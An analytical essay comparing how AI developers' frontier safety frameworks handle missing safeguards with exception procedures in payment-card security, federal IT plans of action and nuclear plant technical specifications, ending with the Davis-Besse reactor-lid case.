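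In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies alongside the Preparedness Framework and covers somewhat different risks, including harmful manipulation. It also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

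Under its framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels "unless additional mitigation measures are implemented that sufficiently minimize risk". Any measure that meets this standard is enough. The rule does not distinguish temporary measures from permanent ones or set a date by which a permanent measure must replace a temporary one.

The sentence is about deployment. OpenAI adds that it may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the residual risk is acceptable. This suggests that it would otherwise withhold approval, but OpenAI does not say that training must stop.

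The most useful addition is that OpenAI must document why it considers the risk acceptable, including the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. For a model limited to vetted hospitals, one such condition might be that a hospital's accounts are stolen. This requirement could partly substitute for an expiry date, since staff would know in advance what should make them reconsider. It would be more useful if OpenAI had also said what happens when one of the conditions occurs, such as suspending access.

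### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and response plans

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and the company runs tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one. In the first version, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model set off the tests before the right protections were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold, or use additional protocols such as more precise tests. The aim was that no model should reach a critical level without appropriate security, or be deployed without appropriate safeguards.

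Version 2, from February 2025, introduced the alert threshold, a test result suggesting that a model might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. When a model crosses the threshold, the company estimates how close it is to the critical level, analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. If the model is still far from that level, the plan may consist of further tests. If the available protections may not be enough, the plan may involve pausing deployment or development until they are.

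An early alert is valuable because it gives engineers time to finish a safeguard before it is required. But the response plan comes after the alert, when the company already has a promising model and knows what it would lose by delaying. The 2025 version made this worse by changing a hold from one of two things the company said it would do in 2024 to something a plan might include.

The company kept this tentative style in the version it published later in 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that this version relies heavily on discretionary phrases, and quote a list of deployment safeguards that it "may include" once a model reaches a critical level for misuse. Its security levels are more definite, because they refer to a scale from the research organisation RAND and come with reasons for each level. But the quoted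 passage says only that stronger security is "recommended", so the company could fall short of it without breaking a promise.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Other developers' frameworks from 2025 differ mostly in how firmly they commit the developer to stopping. Microsoft's wording is among the plainest, saying that if the company identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause both development and deployment until its mitigations are adequate. Amazon promises not to deploy a model that exceeds its thresholds unless appropriate safeguards are in place, so its commitment mainly concerns release.

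Stelling and colleagues found that Meta clearly commits to stopping development if its mitigations fail. However, the commitment applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. If a rival's model could already help someone carry out the same attack, Meta's model would arguably not uniquely enable it, and the commitment would not apply. Meta therefore takes rivals into account when deciding whether it needs safeguards, while OpenAI does so when judging the safeguards themselves.

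xAI promises the least. It "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". The company would first have to decide that it could not justify the risk, and even then the shutdown would be optional.

### A named substitute or a general test of risk

The table compares Anthropic's old clause with the rules of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Rule | Trigger | Permitted substitute | Approver | Fallback |
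|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, section 6.2 (2024–26) | A model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready | Interim measures with the same level of assurance | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Withdraw the model, or delete its weights |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, High | A model reaches High and the company wants to deploy it | Any safeguards or deployment conditions that sufficiently minimize the risk | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | No deployment |
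| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, Critical | A model reaches Critical | The same, but during development as well | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework | Residual risk exceeds acceptable levels | Any further mitigations that sufficiently minimize the risk | Not named in the rule; the Safety Advisory Group advises | No deployment |
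| Google DeepMind, version 2 (2025) | A model crosses an alert threshold | Whatever the response plan contains | A corporate governance body, for deployment | A possible hold on deployment or development |

Anthropic had a fixed standard and a separate clause for missing it. OpenAI needs no such clause because its main test is flexible. Suppose two companies have each finished a model whose filters are eight weeks late, and both want to offer it to the same vetted hospitals until the filters are ready. Anthropic's clause would require the first company to determine that a required safeguard is missing, find a substitute that gives the same assurance, get two executives to approve it and send the plan to the Board. A general test of risk would require the second to conclude that offering the model to vetted hospitals is safe enough. Both could release their models on the same day with identical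 protections, but only the first would have a record that a required safeguard was missing.

Because of that record, the first company's directors can later ask why its filters are still unfinished. The second company has approved an ordinary deployment, which can continue until new evidence prompts a review. Outsiders could count exceptions, but it would be harder for them to notice if the second company gradually lowered its standard for what is "sufficient" over several releases, because each release would look like a normal approval.

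There is still a good argument for the general test, because a substitute can match the required safeguards only if someone has worked out what they are. Nobody had done this for the most dangerous capabilities when the companies wrote these policies. Anthropic had not defined its ASL-4 protections, and OpenAI had no standard for its Critical level. A developer in that position can still ask how much risk remains. It also seems wrong to hold back a well-protected model because its protections differ from a list written two years earlier.

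The general test probably leads to safer decisions, but it is a weaker promise because the company decides what counts as enough when it already has a model to release. Publishing the pass marks before testing would remove much of this weakness. This would take little extra work because OpenAI's staff already have to set a pass mark for each safeguard, although the company might reasonably withhold details that would help attackers.

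### How precise the frameworks are

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks' shortcomings is by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave lower marks for "may" than for "will". One researcher scored three of the assessment's four parts, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

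One of Stelling and colleagues' criteria was whether a company has a clear policy of stopping development when it cannot meet its own standard for safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored 50 percent, and the other eight companies scored 25 percent or less. These results are less encouraging than METR's count of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, because Stelling and colleagues also graded how clear and binding each commitment was.

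They found few precise details about the safeguards themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest for safeguards against misuse, at 40 percent, and the rest scored between 10 and 30 percent. No company scored above 10 percent for setting a measurable target, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get past the safeguards. Scores for security measures varied much more. Amazon scored 74 percent for nearly three pages of detail, including named encryption standards, and Microsoft scored 49 percent, while Meta scored 10 percent and xAI scored zero.

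The scores for stopping and for precision are most informative together. xAI was in the top group for its pause policy but described no security measures specific enough to earn any credit. Nobody outside the company could tell when its security had fallen short, so its promise to stop would be almost impossible to enforce. Amazon, by contrast, described its security in detail but did not clearly commit to halting development without it.

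The individual scores should be read with some caution. xAI's optional shutdown received the same 50 percent as OpenAI's instruction to halt, which seems generous to xAI, and the scale has no steps between 25, 50 and 75 percent to separate them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. The scores measure what companies put in writing, so a developer with strong private practices could do badly. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. The finding about measurable targets is more reliable than the rankings because all twelve companies did badly on it, so it does not depend on small differences between scores.

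## Compensating controls in payment-card security

Since at least 2009, businesses that handle payment cards have had a formal procedure for replacing a missing safeguard. The current rules are in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). The standard covers any business that stores, processes or transmits card data, or whose systems could affect its security. The Council, an industry body founded by the card companies, writes the standard but does not enforce it. Card brands and merchants' banks decide who must prove that they comply.

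The Council groups its requirements under twelve headings, from network security to staff policies. Many are much more specific than anything in an AI safety framework. A business that stores full card numbers must make them unreadable, for example by encrypting them. It may not keep a card's security code after the bank authorizes the payment, even in encrypted form. A company that wants to use a different protection can therefore compare it with a specific requirement. Anthropic had a less definite standard for comparison when it required "the same level of assurance" as filters it had not finished building.

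### What a substitute must achieve

Only a business with a "legitimate" and documented technical or business constraint may use a compensating control. The typical case is an old system that nobody can update, according to an interview in the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach*. The appendix does not define when a business constraint is legitimate, so someone has to judge whether, for instance, high cost is enough.

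A compensating control must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement. Suppose a company has to review its security logs every day. A weekly review by more senior staff would have the same intent but less rigour, because an intruder could go unnoticed for six days longer.

A compensating control must also provide a "similar level of defense" against the risk that the requirement addresses. For most requirements, the Council publishes a short objective that helps companies make this comparison. "Similar" is a slightly looser standard than Anthropic's "same", but the Council adds conditions that Anthropic did not.

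One condition is that a compensating control must go "above and beyond" the rest of the standard. The Council's example concerns administrators' passwords, which a company must encrypt when they travel over a network. A company that cannot do this may not substitute complex passwords or account lockouts after failed logins. Neither measure stops an eavesdropper from reading a password in transit, and the standard already requires both, so counting them as compensation would leave the company with one safeguard fewer than companies that encrypt.

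The Council does allow a company to use a measure that the standard requires elsewhere but not for the item in question. A company can also combine existing measures with new ones. If a supplier has not yet released a security update, for example, the company might isolate the vulnerable machine, limit which devices can connect to it and monitor all its traffic. If this rule applied to AI, a developer whose misuse filters were not ready could not offer as a substitute the account monitoring that its framework already requires, but it could offer much stronger monitoring.

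The company must also address any additional risk from not meeting the original requirement. Finally, the control has to work now and in the future, and cannot make up for a task the company missed. If a company skipped a network scan two quarters ago, extra scans today cannot show what an intruder did before covering their tracks. The Council added this point in version 4.0. Lauren Holloway, its director of data security standards, said in the interview that the Council had never intended to allow retroactive fixes. The need for a clarification suggests that some companies had tried them.

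### A worked example

Suppose a hotel group keeps its bookings in a program from the 1990s that stores guests' card numbers as plain text. The group plans to replace the program but cannot do so before its next assessment. It has to complete a worksheet with six fields, which might look like this:

| Field | What the hotel group writes |
|---|---|
| Constraints | The program accepts only complete card numbers, and its maker has closed. It crashed in tests with encrypted, shortened and substitute numbers. |
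| Definition of the control | The database runs on an isolated network that only two other servers can reach. These servers release one card number at a time and block any employee account that requests more than 20 in an hour. |
| Objective | The original requirement stops a thief from reading stolen data. The substitute stops a thief from obtaining the data in bulk. |
| Identified risk | Anyone who gets a copy of the database, from a stolen disk or a backup, can read every number. |
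| Validation | Testers tried to reach the database from the office network and to extract 1,000 numbers through each permitted server. Every attempt failed. |
| Maintenance | An engineer checks the connection rules every week. Testers repeat their attacks every six months and after any change to the system. |

The group leaves out two useful measures, logging access to the database and deleting numbers it no longer needs, because the standard already requires them.

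The worksheet should fail as it stands because the group has identified the risk from stolen disks and backups but has done nothing about it. The group could fix this by encrypting each backup on a separate machine, locking the server in a cage and destroying old disks on site.

Even then, the two protections would not be equal against every attack. The substitute may work better than encryption against a thief who takes over an employee's account, because an ordinary booking system decrypts card numbers for anyone who logs in as staff. But if a thief gets past the cage and takes the disk, encryption works much better. The Council lets a company name a different objective for its substitute, so the substitute could still be allowed despite this difference. Someone has to decide whether better protection against one kind of theft makes up for worse protection against another.

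The form has no field for the date when the group will meet the original requirement. The group could postpone the new program for years, as long as the compensating control keeps passing its assessments.

### Who checks the result

An assessor must evaluate every compensating control against all the criteria at each annual assessment. The PCI Security Standards Council leaves approval to the Qualified Security Assessors it trains, because it is not on site and cannot see a company's other defences. The company includes the results in its compliance report, which goes to the bank or card brand that requested it. Businesses that assess themselves record their controls in a questionnaire instead, which is a weaker check.

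In June 2026, the PCI Security Standards Council stressed in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* that an assessor who helped design or implement a control is not allowed to assess it. Companies normally choose and pay their assessors, which limits this independence, but it is still much more than Anthropic's section 6.2 provided.

A competent assessor can establish that a control exists, works as described and addresses every risk on the worksheet, but cannot prove that the worksheet lists every risk. The assessor also cannot measure whether two very different protections are equally good overall, because that depends on how often each kind of attack will happen. Attack frequency is hard to estimate even for card theft, which has a long history, and harder for a new AI model whose dangerous uses nobody has seen yet.

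### Companies that choose a different control

Since version 4.0, companies that could meet a requirement as written have also been able to achieve its objective with a design of their own, which the Council calls the customized approach. Compensating controls are for companies that cannot meet a requirement as written. A company can use both for the same requirement, for example by applying a compensating control to an old server and its own malware defence to newer machines.

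The customized approach requires more evidence. The company has to analyse the risks, test each control and keep monitoring whether it works. The assessor then devises and runs separate tests. Some requirements are not eligible for this approach, and companies that use the self-assessment questionnaire cannot use it. A company whose own design fails to meet the objective may not add a compensating control to make up the difference.

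OpenAI's general test of risk gives a developer similar freedom. The main difference is that a card business must meet an objective that someone else published in advance, and an assessor must agree that it has.

### Evidence from assessments and breaches

Compensating controls are common. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*, based on assessments of card businesses, found that in 2023, 25.4 percent of organisations used at least one. The share had ranged from 17.6 to 41.8 percent since 2015. Companies used them most often for the requirement on secure systems and software, at 15.9 percent. Only 1.6 percent used one because they could not make stored card numbers unreadable, so the hotel group's problem is rare.

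The samples seem to be small. Verizon's 2023 percentages for the twelve main requirements are all consistent with a total of 63 organisations, in which case 1.6 percent would be a single company. The 2022 figures are consistent with a total of 34, so the rise in compensating controls from 17.6 to 25.4 percent between those years could easily be chance. The figures also do not separate good substitutes from poor ones. Verizon's *The State of PCI DSS Compliance* (2022) says that using compensating controls is not bad in general, though designing, documenting and validating them takes extra work.

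Verizon's data on what happens between annual assessments are more worrying. The data come from interim checks of organisations that had nearly all passed an earlier assessment, yet only 14.3 percent had every required control in place in 2023, down from 55.4 percent in 2016. The average shortfall was only 4.5 percent of controls, and Verizon attributes part of the 2023 decline to the work of moving to version 4.0. A compensating control can lapse as easily as an ordinary one, so a finding that the two are equivalent may be out of date within months.

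Some companies that lost card data have said they complied with the standard at the time. According to Vijayan (2015), the Council rejected such claims, arguing that a fully compliant company cannot be breached. This argument is circular because the breach serves as proof that the company did not comply.

The Council's view has some independent support. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* reported that, in nearly 300 card breaches Verizon had investigated since 2010, no organisation was fully compliant at the time of the breach. About half of the organisations in Verizon's interim checks were fully compliant in 2015 and 2016, so the result is unlikely to be chance. However, investigators who know that a breach occurred will probably look harder for a failed control than an assessor would have beforehand. The figure also does not show whether compensating controls failed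 more often than the requirements they replaced.

### Plans that admit the gap

A company with a valid compensating control counts as meeting the requirement. US federal agencies also use plans of action and milestones, which instead record a requirement as unmet. Such a plan lists the tasks needed to fix a security weakness, the staff and money required, and a completion date for each milestone, according to *Plans of Action and Milestones* (2025), an audit by the Social Security Administration's inspector general.

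A compensating control substitutes another safeguard for the required one, while a plan of action tolerates the gap. If a federal agency owned the hotel group's database, it could record that the card numbers were unencrypted, set a date for replacing the program and keep using it in the meantime. A senior official would have to accept the remaining risk. OPM OIG's *Audit of the Information Technology Security Controls* (2026), by the inspector general of the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM), notes that staff do not have to fix weaknesses listed in a plan of action before the official authorizes a system, although the official can insist on it. If staff cannot fix a weakness, the agency can formally accept the risk instead.

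Agencies can combine the two methods. At the Department of Agriculture, staff can use compensating controls to reduce the risk from a weakness. But USDA OIG's *Evaluation of Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&Ms) Process* (2026) describes a departmental risk acceptance form that also allows a risk to be accepted without such controls. A plan can therefore set a firm date and still leave a system without extra protection until then.

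The process can work well. OPM's auditors found that the plans for the agency's public records request system were up to date and covered every identified weakness. Their one complaint about the system's authorization was that only a former official had signed it. The current official had therefore never formally accepted the risks.

Other audits found serious problems:

- At the Department of Agriculture, agencies did not record required completion dates and milestones, and did not fix weaknesses promptly. The chief information officer's staff blamed a lack of resources, but had not set up alternative measures to use while waiting for them.
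- OPM OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) found more than 740 unmet or partly met controls across 35 systems, but only 208 open plans. One plan might cover several controls, but the auditors concluded that OPM had not documented its risks consistently. Three systems had encryption weaknesses whose planned completion dates had passed without anyone updating them.
- The Internal Revenue Service created 12,089 plans between 2005 and August 2022, and 2,555 were still open, according to MeriTalk's *TIGTA Clobbers IRS for Slow Work on Security Weaknesses*. Nextgov's *IRS must speed up efforts to resolve IT security weaknesses* (2023) reported that more than 500 were late, including 23 for critical or high risks. The service agreed with all four recommendations in the underlying audit, TIGTA's *Security Weaknesses Are Not Timely Resolved and Effectively Managed* (2023).
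- Staff at a veterans' hospital system in Spokane missed deadlines for fixing critical weaknesses and had not written the required plans at all, according to VA OIG's *Inspection of Information Security at the VA Spokane Healthcare System in Washington* (2026).

These audits do not show how common such failures are across government, because inspectors general look for problems and often choose their cases. Agencies can also improve. The Department of Veterans Affairs said it had cut the number of plans more than a year old by 93 percent in fiscal 2025, FedScoop reported, but the lower count does not show how many weaknesses staff fixed and how many risks they accepted.

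Still, the audits give good reason to doubt that a completion date is enough. OPM authorizes a system on the condition that work continues on its open plans, but missing a date does not automatically suspend the system. One of its encryption plans had been open since fiscal 2022. By contrast, nuclear operators must begin shutting down a reactor if they cannot restore certain safety equipment in time.

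## Operating a nuclear plant with safety equipment out of service

Each American nuclear plant's licence includes operating rules called technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work while the reactor is running. For most failures, they also set a time limit for repairs. The owner can't change these limits without approval from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

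### Limiting conditions for operation

Section 50.36 of the federal nuclear regulations (*Technical specifications*, in eCFR, the government's online edition) governs what a plant's technical specifications contain. It defines a limiting condition for operation as the lowest level of equipment performance needed to run the plant safely. When a reactor no longer meets such a condition, the owner must shut it down or "follow any remedial action permitted by the technical specifications" until the reactor meets the condition again.

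The permitted remedial action is the equivalent of an exception clause. Unlike the interim measures in section 6.2 of Anthropic's framework, it usually has a deadline, and the NRC has approved both the action and the deadline before any equipment fails.

Owners need a limiting condition for anything that meets one of four criteria:

- instruments that warn the control room of serious deterioration in the barrier around the reactor's coolant;
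- operating limits and design features that the plant's accident analyses take as their starting point;
- equipment that those analyses rely on to control an accident;
- other equipment that experience or risk calculations have shown to be significant for public safety.

The owner gets time to repair a lost protection, but must shut the reactor down without any grace period if it exceeds a safety limit. These limits protect the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity, and the owner cannot restart the reactor until the NRC agrees.

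Plants can be given time for repairs because they have spare equipment. Under the single-failure criterion, a plant must be able to handle an accident even if any one component of its safety systems fails. Suppose a plant has two emergency generators and needs only one. If one breaks, the other can still do the job, but the plant no longer has a spare. The NRC explained in a 1980 letter that the time allowed for repairs is a temporary relaxation of this criterion. The repair time is now called the completion time, and older documents call it the allowed outage time.

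This is tolerance in the sense used earlier. The owner has to show only that the plant will not be down to one generator for long, not that it is as safe with one as with two.

### One failed diesel generator

A reactor needs electricity for cooling even after it shuts down, because the fuel keeps producing heat. The power normally comes from the grid, with diesel generators as the backup. According to the NRC's (2001) standard explanations for one reactor type, each generator serves one emergency circuit. It starts automatically if the voltage on that circuit drops or the reactor loses coolant pressure, and it takes over once the outside supply has disconnected.

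The NRC publishes model rules for each major design, including NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse plants. A typical plant of this kind must have two connections to the grid and two diesel generators. The time for repairs depends on what it has lost:

| Out of service | Time to restore |
|---|---|
| One grid connection | 72 hours |
| One diesel generator | 72 hours |
| Both grid connections | 24 hours |
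| One grid connection and one diesel generator | 12 hours |
| Both diesel generators | 2 hours |

Suppose one diesel generator fails a test at 6 a.m. on Monday. Staff have until 7 a.m. to check the grid connections, and must repeat the check every eight hours. They also look for faults that the failure has made more serious. For example, if a cooling pump on the working generator's circuit is broken, the matching pump on the failed generator's circuit has no backup power. Staff then have four hours before they must treat both pumps as out of service.

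When an emergency diesel generator fails at a nuclear plant, operators have 24 hours to either establish that the fault does not affect the remaining generators or start them to prove that they work. Protections that share a flaw may fail together, so the loss of one is a reason to check the others. *Q89 — EDG Common Mode Failure TS 3.8.1.1*, a practice question for reactor operators, describes a plant where one of three generators has failed because of a bad relay and the other two contain the same model of relay. The correct answer is to test both within 24 hours and repair the first by a later deadline.

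If the generator still does not work at 6 a.m. on Thursday, the owner has to shut the reactor down. Operators must stop the chain reaction by noon and bring the plant to cold shutdown, with its coolant below about 93°C, by 6 p.m. on Friday. The NRC (2001) set the same 6- and 36-hour limits for a different component, citing experience that crews can shut down from full power in that time without straining the plant's systems. For some failures, the NRC now lets plants stop at a hotter state in which more of their cooling equipment remains usable. If workers repair the generator at any point, the plant no longer has to continue shutting down.

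When a plant's technical specifications require a shutdown, the owner must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within four hours of starting it and submit a written report within 60 days of completing it.

Even the two-hour limit for losing both generators allows some delay, because a shutdown removes the plant's output from the grid and can disturb the grid when the plant has no other source of power. Halting a training run poses no comparable physical danger, so this justification for a grace period does not apply to most AI development.

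The specifications are stricter about starting a reactor than about keeping one running. An owner may start a reactor with some kinds of equipment out of service after assessing the risk, but the standard specifications don't allow this for diesel generators. If a diesel generator fails while the reactor is already running, the owner may keep the reactor running for three days. Anthropic's section 6.2 made no such distinction between a model already released and one awaiting release.

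### Longer limits and overlapping faults

Individual plants can obtain different limits. One plant's specifications allow seven days for a failed diesel generator. A temporary note extended this to 14 days if the generator was unavailable only because workers were cleaning and coating its main fuel tank. The extension applied only while the fuel in the smaller tank beside the engine stayed above the low-level alarm point.

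The same plant had to meet the whole limiting condition again within 14 days of first failing to meet it. Without this second limit, an owner could in principle keep the plant running indefinitely through a series of overlapping faults. A grid connection might fail on the sixth day of a generator repair, and another generator might fail just before workers restored the connection. Workers would finish each repair on time, but the plant would never have its full set of power sources.

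The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard specifications once included second time limits, which stopped plants from operating indefinitely under a chain of overlapping exceptions. The commission later removed these limits and now expects owners to prevent such chains through their own administrative controls, which is a weaker safeguard than a date in the licence. AI developers could face the same problem if they allowed ninety days for each safety filter that was late, because a new model might need a new exception before the old one ended.

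### The default shutdown

No list of remedial actions can cover every failure. A general rule called LCO 3.0.3 (limiting condition for operation) therefore applies when the owner has not completed a listed action and the specifications provide no other, when the specifications contain no action for the failure, or when the listed action is to follow LCO 3.0.3. Losing all emergency core cooling at a Westinghouse plant would trigger this rule.

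The owner has one hour to begin preparing for shutdown. Counting from the start of that hour, the reactor must reach hot standby, with the chain reaction stopped, within 7 hours, hot shutdown within 13 hours and cold shutdown within 37 hours. The one-hour limit applies however minor the fault, so an owner may have to begin a shutdown over something with little effect on safety. The main advantage is that the deadlines already determine what happens while staff look for a solution, which Anthropic's section 6.2 left open.

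### Calculating the added risk

The original limits rested largely on engineering judgement. In early guidance on lost power sources, the NRC observed that a plant with more sources than it needs can lose one and still meet its limiting condition. The guidance covered plants without that margin, and gave them 72 hours to repair one diesel generator. Owners who want a longer limit now usually support their request with a calculation:

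**added core-damage probability = (damage frequency with the part out − normal frequency) × duration**

Core damage means overheating severe enough to damage the reactor's fuel. Engineers estimate its frequency with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how equipment failures and human errors could combine to cause an accident.

If the normal frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year and rises to 5 in 100,000 while a diesel generator is out of service, the increase is 4 in 100,000 a year. Over 14 days, the added probability is 0.00004 × 14/365, or about 1.5 in a million. Over 7 days it is about 0.8 in a million, and over the standard 72 hours about 0.3 in a million.

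The NRC's guideline for such requests is in Regulatory Guide 1.177, *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011). NRC staff regard an added risk of less than 1 in a million from one outage as small, and the limit is ten times stricter for accidents that could cause a large early release of radioactivity. In this example, the longest outage within the guideline would be about nine days, so the 7-day limit would pass and the 14-day limit would not.

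The first edition, from 1998, set a stricter guideline of 5 in 10 million, which would have allowed only about four and a half days. The current edition is the NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (January 2021). Staff can also accept up to 1 in 100,000 if the owner takes effective measures to reduce the risk during the outage. Besides passing the calculation, owners must avoid dangerous combinations of equipment outages and keep adequate safety margins.

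A limit on the risk from each outage does not limit the total over a year. Four seven-day outages in a year would each meet the limit but together add about 3 in a million to that year's risk. The NRC therefore also considers how allowing longer outages would change the plant's average annual risk.

The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of an AI model running for eight weeks behind old filters. Reactor engineers can base many of their rates on decades of records of pump, valve and generator failures, but AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophic misuse.

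### Risk-informed completion times

A fixed time limit is based on the rest of the plant being in its normal condition. The NRC allows some owners to calculate a limit from the equipment actually available, and calls this a risk-informed completion time. In 2007, the South Texas Project nuclear plant became the first to use such limits across much of its specifications.

The ordinary time limit applies first. Before it expires, the owner can calculate how long the reactor could run with the equipment out of service before this added 1 in 100,000 to the probability of core damage, or 1 in a million to the probability of a large early release. The repair is due when the plant reaches either figure or after 30 days, whichever comes first.

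With the diesel generator from the example out of service, the plant would take about 91 days to reach 1 in 100,000, so the 30-day maximum applies. But if a cooling pump also failed and raised the damage frequency to 50 in 100,000 a year, the limit would fall to about seven and a half days. Staff must recalculate when the plant's condition changes, so a new failure can bring the deadline forward.

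The flexible limit allows more risk than the guideline for fixed limits. Thirty days without the generator would add a risk of about 3.3 in a million, more than three times the usual figure for a small increase. In return, owners have to manage the risk as it grows, for example by postponing other maintenance or protecting the equipment that still works. They also cannot use the calculation to deliberately take both redundant systems out of service.

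This resembles OpenAI's general test of risk, since the decision depends on the whole situation rather than on one missing safeguard. But the NRC reviews the plant's risk model and methods before the owner may use them, and the owner knows the acceptable level of risk before the equipment fails. The 30-day maximum also protects against some errors in the model, because a calculation that wrongly showed almost no risk could not justify running for a year without the equipment.

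### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The NRC has so far kept its requirement for limiting conditions during a broad revision of its rules, which President Trump ordered in May 2025 through Executive Order 14300. In July 2026, section 50.36 still required owners to shut down a reactor or follow a permitted remedial action when a limiting condition was not met. Part 53, the NRC's new optional framework for commercial reactors, also requires limiting conditions for safety-related equipment, according to the eCFR.

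The largest proposal came the same month, but none of its 17 provisions summarised in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) changes limiting conditions or completion times. The most relevant provision would let owners use quantitative risk results to show that a change to their plant does not need the NRC's approval. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the NRC hoped to have a final rule ready for the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

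The NRC would also remove the 20-year limit on early site permits, which settle safety and environmental questions about a location before a company applies to build there. It argues that renewal is not tied to any change at the site. Time-sensitive information, such as population data, would still stop counting as settled after 20 years unless the permit holder updated it. This is a reasonable way to decide which exceptions need an expiry date. Permission to run with a missing generator or an untested filter needs one, because the risk accumulates or the evidence becomes outdated.

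In September, the NRC proposed further changes to its reactor rules. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists new requirements for reporting nonemergency events and less routine record-keeping, but no change to completion times. Weaker reporting could still make it harder for outsiders to see how often plants have trouble staying within their limits. The first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor programmes, as *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported in October.

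### Notices of enforcement discretion

If a repair needs a few hours more than the specifications allow, the owner can ask the NRC for a notice of enforcement discretion, in which the agency agrees not to enforce a particular requirement for a short time. The requirement stays in force, so the owner still violates it.

Only the licence holder can request an exception. It usually does so by telephone as the deadline approaches, then confirms the request in writing. It must explain what failed and why it could not have avoided the problem or sought a licence amendment earlier. It must also show that complying would bring no safety benefit, typically because an unnecessary shutdown would be riskier than finishing the repair. Finally, it must describe the compensatory measures it will use.

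NRC staff guidance has used an added core-damage probability of 5 in 10 million as a benchmark for these requests. In the diesel example, that would allow about four and a half extra days. Notices normally last for hours or days, long enough for the owner to finish the repair or for the NRC to process an urgent licence amendment. The agency publishes its decision, and its inspectors check whether the owner gave an accurate account and kept its promises. They can still penalise the owner if poor maintenance caused the failure. Over the past decade, the NRC has generally granted only a handful of notices a year.

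The procedure is unusually formal even for the NRC. EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, a document highly critical of the agency, argues that the NRC accepts most violations of its existing rules without any structured analysis, and that enforcement discretion is the exception. Its examples of such violations include fire-protection failures at South Texas Project. If this is right, an owner asking for one more day with a generator out of service may face closer scrutiny than an owner with a much older fire-safety problem. A strict exception procedure has limited value when people can leave a requirement unmet without using it.

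### Departing from the licence in an emergency

Operators facing an accident may have no time to ask permission. Section 50.54(x) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), which applies to every reactor operating licence, lets the licence holder in an emergency take reasonable action that departs from its licence or technical specifications. The action must be immediately necessary to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent way to provide adequate or equivalent protection within the rules.

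A licensed senior operator at the plant must approve any such departure from the specifications beforehand, and the owner must tell the NRC about it as soon as practical, and within an hour at most. For example, if an accident disabled the normal cooling pumps and the only remaining way to cool the fuel involved opening a valve that the specifications require to stay closed, the crew could open it.

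Paragraph (x) has a much narrower purpose than enforcement discretion. An owner cannot use it to avoid the cost of a shutdown, because that cost is not an immediate danger to the public. Some AI frameworks also have emergency clauses, but a reactor crew can use paragraph (x) only to protect people from imminent harm.

### Davis-Besse

The best-known failure of a negotiated delay occurred at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio owned by FirstEnergy. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A nozzle that cracked all the way around could shoot out and let coolant escape. In August, the NRC asked the plants most likely to have such cracks to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year.

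FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order that would have forced an earlier shutdown, but in late November they agreed to let the plant run until 16 February. In return, FirstEnergy promised compensatory measures. It lowered the reactor's operating temperature slightly to slow any cracking, kept backup safety equipment available, and assigned an operator to a critical emergency cooling task.

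In March 2002, workers found a large cavity in the reactor's lid. Coolant had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the boric acid in it had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick had been holding back coolant at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch, and it was not designed to contain that pressure.

The compensatory measures targeted cracked nozzles, and none of them repaired or detected corrosion in the lid, which was a more serious risk.

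The plant's technical specifications already prohibited any leak through the vessel or its nozzles and required a prompt shutdown if staff found one. But a completion time generally starts when staff discover a failure, so deadlines for repairs are of little use without deadlines for tests. By postponing the inspection, the NRC and FirstEnergy also postponed the discovery that would have required the shutdown.

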